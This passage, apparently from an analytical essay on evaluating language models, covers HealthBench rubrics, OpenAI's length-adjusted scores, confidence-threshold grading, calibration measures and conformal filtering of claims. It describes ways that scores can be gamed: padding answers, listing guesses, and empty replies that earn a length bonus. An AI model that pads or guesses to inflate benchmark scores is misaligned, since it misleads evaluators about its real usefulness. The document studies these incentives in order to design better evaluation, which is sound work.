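Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate escalation (telling people when to seek care) among the qualities that the rubrics assess. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and the score is

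$$s = \frac{\sum_{k\,\text{met}} w_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

If the ten points about the car were a HealthBench rubric, each with a weight of 1, A would score 0.60 and B 0.90, the same as their coverage. If the expert had also foreseen three of B's six errors and written a criterion with a weight of −1 for each, B's score would drop to 0.60. The other three errors would not lower its score, because no criterion covers them.

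Scores also depend on how the tester presents the conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the standard testing code sent models only the user's last message, so a model could receive a request for "a table" without the earlier message that gave its topic. When they sent the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 0.522 to 0.585, a bigger difference than several of the gaps between models on these benchmarks.

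### OpenAI's length adjustment

Because developers can use length to raise scores without making a model more useful, OpenAI began to report a length-adjusted score in 2026. For a reply of $\ell$ characters,

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. To find $c$, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the effect on scores. The coefficient therefore estimates how much an OpenAI model's score rises when the model is told to write more. OpenAI reports $c$ as points lost per 500 characters on a scale of 0 to 100. Dividing by 50,000 gives the loss per character on a scale of 0 to 1, so 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional becomes 0.0000294.

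| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | $c$ | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.0000040 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 0.0000294 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 0.0000598 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 0.0000784 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

B scores clearly higher than A with the Professional coefficient and clearly lower with the HealthBench Hard coefficient. The two answers tie when $c$ is about 0.0000588, which is B's lead in coverage (0.30) divided by its extra length (5,100 characters). The coefficient for the full HealthBench is just above that, so A scores slightly higher with it.

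Of the constants in the formula, only the coefficient affects how models rank. If OpenAI had chosen 1,000 instead of 2,000, every score on a benchmark would shift by the same amount, and the order would stay the same.

OpenAI's own models show how large the effect can be. The table gives their scores on the full HealthBench.

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
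|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first to last, because its replies were 2,222 characters over the reference length, which lowers its score by 13.3 points. GPT-5.5 then scores 5.6 points higher than GPT-5.1, whereas the unadjusted scores would suggest that OpenAI's models got worse at answering health questions between those two versions. After the adjustment, the original GPT-5 narrowly leads all its successors.

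The adjustment matters less on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.5 wrote longer replies than GPT-5.4 and led it by 5.3 points before the adjustment and 3.7 after.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks models on several medical benchmarks, also uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. It adjusts each reply's score before averaging and restricts only the final average to the range from 0 to 100. The order matters because a poor, very long reply can have an adjusted score below zero, and raising that score to zero before averaging would remove part of the penalty.

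### What the adjustment does to reported gains

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of training medical models with fully public data and code. Training six existing models this way raised all their scores on the full HealthBench. The largest model, the Swiss Apertus-70B, rose from 39.4 to 49.3.

Its answers had also become longer. After a length adjustment, the scores were 35.7 and 40.3, so the gain shrank from about 10 points to 4.6. For two of the other models, EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B, the adjustment turned a gain into a statistically significant loss.

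Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took their coefficient, 1.47 points per 500 characters, from OpenAI's public testing code. OpenAI's system card lists that figure for HealthBench Professional, but lists 2.99 for the full HealthBench, which they used. Their adjustments imply that Apertus-70B's answers averaged about 3,300 characters before training and 5,100 after. With the higher coefficient, the adjusted scores would be about 31.9 before training and 31.0 after, so the gain would disappear.

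The training did have an effect. In a separate test, three language models compared answers to 516 cases written by clinicians, and by majority vote the trained Apertus-70B had a win rate of 89.7% against the original. If the judges had simply favored length, they would probably have preferred the trained model most strongly where its answers were longest relative to the original's, but for this model there was almost no such correlation. This doesn't rule out a general preference for long answers, since the trained model's were usually longer, but it suggests that at least some of the added text was useful.

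The adjustment affects KMed-31B even more. Developers trained this medical model partly on rubrics and did not limit the length of its answers. These scores are for HealthBench Hard, with the models answering without a separate reasoning step.

| Model | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (KMed-31B's starting point) | 23.0 | 18.5 |

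After the adjustment for length, KMed-31B falls from first place to third, 16 points behind GPT-5.6-sol. The adjustments imply that KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, which is why GPT-5.6-sol gains points. KMed-31B is still better than the model it started from, but its lead shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, KMed-31B's score falls from 50.2 to 43.1 but it stays in third place, while Claude Opus 5 loses its lead over GPT-5.6-sol.

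The adjustment can also change which training method looks better. While developing a version of KMed-31B that reasons before answering, its developers compared two rewards based on the same kind of rubric. In one, the judge scored each criterion separately and the reward added up the scores, while in the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench Hard, separate scoring won by 56.2 to 50.5 before the length adjustment, but it had made the answers about twice as long, so it lost by 3.8 to 31.9 after the adjustment.

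### Padding and needed detail cost the same

A character penalty applies equally to padding and needed detail. On HealthBench Professional, a 100-character warning not to take loperamide with a fever adds a 0.3-point penalty, and so does a 100-character paragraph wishing the patient well. The warning can offset its penalty, but only if a physician included it in the rubric.

This objection matters less when every good answer has to be long. If a discharge letter needs 4,000 characters, all the models that write a proper one lose the same 5.9 points, so their ranking doesn't change. The penalty is unfair to a model that includes a useful detail that the others leave out and the rubric doesn't mention.

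OpenAI's method of fitting the coefficient has a more basic problem. A model told to write more adds useful points as well as filler, and both affect the slope. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own correction in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. Scores rose by 0.058 on a 0-to-1 scale for every 1,000 extra characters.

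They describe this slope as the combined effect of the instruction on length and content, and they present their adjusted scores only as a check on how sensitive the results are. In that check, adjusting the scores of ten models left their ranking unchanged on cases built from real laboratory reports and changed it only a little on simpler cases.

Their slope is nearly identical to OpenAI's for the full HealthBench (0.0000575 per character compared with 0.0000598), but the match is probably a coincidence because their benchmark is in Chinese, where a character carries far more meaning than an English letter. Character counts are also an arbitrary measure of length, since the same advice would lose fewer points in Chinese than in English under OpenAI's formula.

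The coefficient also doesn't measure the burden of extra length on the reader. Reading 500 extra characters takes about the same time in any of the four HealthBench versions, yet the penalty ranges from 0.20 to 3.92 points. This is probably because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, so writing more can't help them much, while on HealthBench Hard they miss most of the available points and can gain much more by writing longer answers. The adjustment is best read as a narrow test of whether a model scored higher than one would expect from its length alone.

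### Aiming at the length target

Once a length adjustment is public, developers can design for it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system gained slightly from a length target, even though it probably satisfied fewer criteria. Their instructions told the system to keep doses and warning signs, so their users may well have benefited. Another developer could get the same gain by cutting whatever the rubrics don't mention.

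The formula can also give undeserved points to very short answers. An empty reply to every question would meet no criteria, but it would be 2,000 characters under the reference length. Applied literally, the formula would give it 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. Gemma-4-31B scored only 18.5 on HealthBench Hard with real answers. An evaluator could prevent this by dropping the bonus for short answers or giving it only to answers that cover the essential points.

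The adjustment also does little to discourage guessing, which matters more for the hypothesis that models write long answers to cover the chance of being wrong. If a rubric has ten equal points, each is worth 0.1. A 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.0029 with the Professional coefficient and 0.0078 with the Hard one, so adding a guess of that length raises the expected score if it has more than about a 3% or 8% chance, respectively, of earning a point. This assumes that no criterion deducts points for that mistake. The penalty removes the incentive to add text that has no chance of scoring, such as a friendly sign-off, but an uncertain model would still improve its expected score by listing most of its candidate answers.

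Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by reporting coverage, factual precision, strict precision and length separately. A single score makes models easier to rank, but it hides a judgment about how much extra reading an extra fact is worth, and a patient and a specialist would judge that differently.

They could also compare models at the same length. OpenAI already runs its models at several verbosity settings to fit the adjustment, so it could publish each model's coverage and precision at every setting. In the used-car example, they could ask the model that wrote B for a 900-character answer. If that answer covered seven of the ten points with no more errors than A, B's model would be better than A's at either length, and B's padding would come from the model's default settings. If it covered only four, B's high coverage would have depended on having room for 30 claims.

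## Measuring whether an answer reports its doubt accurately

Suppose one model answers the earlier football question with "Probably Weghorst, possibly van Dijk" and another answers "Weghorst and van Dijk". Both answers name the right player and one wrong player, so they get the same coverage and, if a grader only counts names, the same precision. The first is more useful because it tells the reader which name is more likely to be right. To give credit for that, a grader has to check whether the doubt in an answer is accurate.

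### How benchmarks grade more than one answer

SimpleQA marks both replies incorrect because both name van Dijk. Under Wei and colleagues' rules, though, a model that gives a single right answer doesn't lose credit for expressing doubt about it.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the benchmark, cut it to 1,000 questions and changed this rule. A reply can now mention several candidate answers as long as it settles on one, and the grader marks only that one. If the reply doesn't settle on one, the grader treats it as not attempted. The table applies both sets of rules to the football question.

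| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Weghorst, but I'd have to check | correct | correct |
| Probably Weghorst, possibly van Dijk | incorrect | correct |
| Probably van Dijk, possibly Weghorst | incorrect | incorrect |
| Either Weghorst or van Dijk, I'm not sure which | incorrect | not attempted |
| Weghorst and van Dijk | incorrect | incorrect |

The new rule gives credit for honestly ranking possible answers, but still gives none for merely listing guesses. It doesn't check what probability "probably" stands for, so a model that is 51% confident and one that is 99% confident can use the same word and get the same grade.

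*SealQA* (2025) and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuse SimpleQA's original wording. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if it adds any false claim, so it would reject an answer with the invented van Dijk penalty, which SimpleQA allows. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) has a separate category for replies that offer two or more candidates without choosing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids the problem by telling models not to list guesses.

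*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which has models investigate crimes in a simulated city, accepts ranked lists of names. Each right name adds its credit divided by its rank, and each wrong name subtracts its credit divided by its rank, up to a total loss of 1. If every name has a credit of 1 and Weghorst is the right name, "Weghorst, van Dijk" scores 0.5 and the reverse order scores −0.5. Adding a less likely second name lowers the expected score. If the two names have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being right, giving only the first has an expected score of $2p_1 - 1$, and giving both has $1.5p_1 + 0.5p_2 - 1$, which is lower when $p_1 > p_2$.

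### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Since ordinary grading rewards guessing, OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucinations proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

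This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams use or have used. Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for SimpleQA in 2024 and noted that none of the models they tested would have scored above zero with a penalty of 9. OpenAI's paper also proposes stating the threshold in the instructions and using the rule in mainstream benchmarks, including ones for programming. With a stated threshold, researchers can test the same model at several levels and see whether it answers less often, and more accurately, as the threshold rises. The paper calls this behavioral calibration.

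Applying the rule to the published SimpleQA Verified results changes which model does best. The models are from 2025, and the scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at $t = 0.5$ | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
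| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, all four models would have scored better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Their instructions didn't mention a threshold, though, and they might have given that answer more often if the instructions had included the rule.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a coding system, which can accept a doubtful patch if later tests will catch its mistakes, with an assistant that answers blind users' questions about images. Some scoring rules only imply a threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence.

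### Scoring each claim

The same rule could be used to decide what goes into a long answer. Suppose a model with a threshold of 0.75 is writing about a little-known painter and could include four claims.

| Claim | Probability of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Her nationality | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The decade of her birth | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| The school where she trained | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| The name of her teacher | 0.40 | −1.4 |

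Only the first two claims belong in the answer. Their expected score is 1.4, compared with −0.6 for all four. If a grader gave a point for each true claim and deducted nothing for false ones, all four would have the higher expected score, 2.85 compared with 1.85.

OpenAI's rule applies to a whole answer, and extending it to individual claims is only an illustration. Under this extension, a claim that the model is 99% sure of would have an expected score of 0.96, even if the claim were as trivial as "painters often use brushes". Scoring claims this way discourages guesses but rewards safe padding, unless the grader also checks whether each claim is needed.

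Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model with a very similar rule. Each claim scored 0.4 if it was right and −0.6 if it was wrong, so including a claim raised the expected score only if the model was more than 60% confident in it. The penalty for wrong claims discourages guesses, and a separate relevance check discourages true but useless claims. An answer that failed this check, or any of the other checks on format and content, scored −1 regardless of how many true claims it had.

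Liu and Wang's model writes out its claims with a confidence for each, then drops those below a cutoff before writing the final answer. They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because, with a single combined reward, the model tended to become highly confident about everything. For the confidence stage, they paired answers that had the same claims but different confidence levels, so the model learned to adjust its confidence without changing the claims.

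Judging the result takes two measures. Expected calibration error sorts claims into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of claims in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of claims. A model could get a perfect score of zero by giving every claim 70% confidence and being right 70% of the time, but that wouldn't help a reader decide which claims to doubt. The second measure is therefore how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

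| Set of prompts | Model | Accuracy of claims | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Original | 74.5% | 0.158 | 0.591 |
| LongFact | Trained | 90.2% | – | 0.669 |
| Biographies | Original | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Biographies | Trained | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose on both sets, but on biographies the calibration error got worse and the separation weakened slightly. On a third set, FactBench, the calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the separation rose from 0.541 to 0.667. Training a model to make fewer false claims therefore doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence gets more accurate.

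In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried OpenAI's rule as written, with a random threshold in each prompt. The threshold had little effect on the small model they trained, which refused to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports better control with a different training method.

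Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence $p$, and averaged the score over all thresholds. The reward becomes $2pz - p^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0.27 if it states 30%.

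They also had the model highlight doubtful steps in a mathematical solution rather than remove them, because later steps may depend on them. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong content improved when the model could withhold or flag doubtful content. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for whole answers and 0.183 for single steps, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.019 on steps. If the logarithms are natural, those gains multiply the ratio by about 2.2, 1.2 and 1.02. Identifying which part of an answer is doubtful seems to be much harder than identifying that the answer is doubtful.

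### Lists that come with a guarantee

A list of candidate answers can be an honest response if the reader knows how often such lists contain the correct answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building these lists, which are called prediction sets.

An evaluator can use 99 questions with known answers to set a cutoff for lists that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The evaluator records the probability that the model gave to each right answer, sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.18, the model answers a new question by listing every candidate with a probability of at least 0.18. If the new question comes from the same mix as the other 99, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the right answer has a 90% chance of making the list.

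| The model's state | Probabilities of the four candidates | Candidates listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 |
| Torn between two | 0.50, 0.44, 0.04, 0.02 | 2 |
| Unsure | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 |
| No idea | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

Here a longer list signals more doubt, and an evaluator can check whether that signal is accurate. The lists should contain the correct answer about 90% of the time, be short on average, and be longer where the model is more often wrong. A model that named all four candidates every time would meet only the first of these requirements.

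*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a scoring rule with a similar effect. The model earns a point for each wrong option it eliminates and loses as many points as there are options if it eliminates the right one. With four options, eliminating one raises the expected score if its chance of being right is below 20%. Eliminating options on that basis leaves almost the same lists as in the table.

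The lists can be long. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, and coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. At a target of 90%, Qwen's lists contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, where it was less accurate. Jais's lists contained 86% in English and 89% in Arabic. Randomly chosen lists would need 90% of the options to meet the same target, so the reader learned almost nothing from the Jais lists.

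The guarantee also covers only the average across lists, so a reader who gives a one-item list a 90% chance of being right would be overconfident. After an adjustment to its probabilities, Qwen was right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic when it listed a single option. Lists containing every option always include the right answer, which helps raise the average.

Open-ended questions have no fixed options, so researchers usually sample several answers and build the list from them. *TECP* (2025) sampled ten answers per question and needed lists of about nine to keep the error rate within 10%. More sampling doesn't always help, because the model may never produce the right answer. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of questions, no method of choosing from those samples can include it for 90%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language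 Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers its guarantee only when the allowed error is large enough.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) comes closest to producing answers like "probably Weghorst, possibly van Dijk". It trains a model to give a fixed number of candidate answers, each with a confidence score. The number of candidates doesn't increase when the model is less certain, but the scores show how much to trust each one.

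### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the same statistics to long answers. The method splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for example by how often it reappears in five other answers to the same prompt. For each answer in a set that people have checked, it finds the lowest cutoff above which every claim is right. It then picks a cutoff high enough to leave only correct claims in the desired share of those answers, deletes the claims below it from new answers, and combines the remaining claims.

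In GPT-4's biographies, this raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and three award nominations, but still mentioned his newspaper, books and teaching. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points.

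A guarantee that every claim in an answer is correct gets harder to meet as claims are added. For a 90% chance that twenty independent claims are all correct, each needs about a 99.5% chance of being correct. But according to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), researchers usually judge a filtered answer by how many claims remain, on the grounds that detail is helpful. An answer padded with safe claims therefore scores well.

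Filtering out unsupported claims to meet a strict target can leave very little text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that two models had written from retrieved documents. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, up from 55.6–76.0% without filtering. But only 4–31% of the claims remained, and only 10–51% of the answers had any text left, with empty answers counted as successes.

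In the setting with the fewest surviving answers, the method met its target mostly by returning empty answers. There, 9.7% of answers had any text, and between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim. So between 29% and 43% of the answers a reader would see were flawed, about the same as with no filtering.

Two features of the experiment made this outcome more likely. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 questions at a time. With so few, a 95% target requires the strictest of the 30 cutoffs, so one stray claim can determine the cutoff. They also scored claims by their similarity to the question and the documents, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

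In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reporting how many answers still contain text after filtering and whether that text is enough to answer the question. They also found that the factuality guarantee can fail when the calibration claims come from a different model. A developer who releases a wordier version of a model would therefore need to calibrate again.

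### Wording, length and readers' trust

Most answers express doubt in words, if at all. One way to test those words is to assign each phrase a range of probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale on which "likely" means 60–70% and "almost certain" means 90–100%, so answers that a model calls likely should be right about 65% of the time. *Check The Scoreboard* includes a rule that scores each answer by its confidence label. A right answer earns 1 point at low confidence, 2 at medium and 3 at high, while a wrong answer loses nothing at low, 2 points at medium and 6 at high. Medium is the best choice when the model's confidence is between 67% and 80%, and high is the best choice above that.

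Models often have more information about their doubt than their stated confidence reflects. When Wei and colleagues asked o1-preview each question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, even though its stated confidence was too high. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* says models still state their confidence poorly unless developers train them to do it.

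Readers can judge an answer only by its text, and the text's length affects their judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, were right on 50–63% of the questions, which the researchers had chosen to cover a range of model confidence.

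With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored between 0.589 and 0.602 on separating the two, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781, so the explanations didn't convey all the information in those probabilities.

In the second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied each reply's wording ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

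People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The Bayes factor was 25 for the first difference, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't, and over 100 for the second. But longer explanations didn't help people spot errors. Separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

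The long explanations contained reasons as well as extra words, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of padding. The participants mostly lacked the expertise to judge those reasons. Still, if the people who grade answers for training react the same way, a longer explanation could raise a wrong answer's score even without a rubric that rewards completeness.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. They could better tell when to distrust the model, but they seldom had a better answer of their own.
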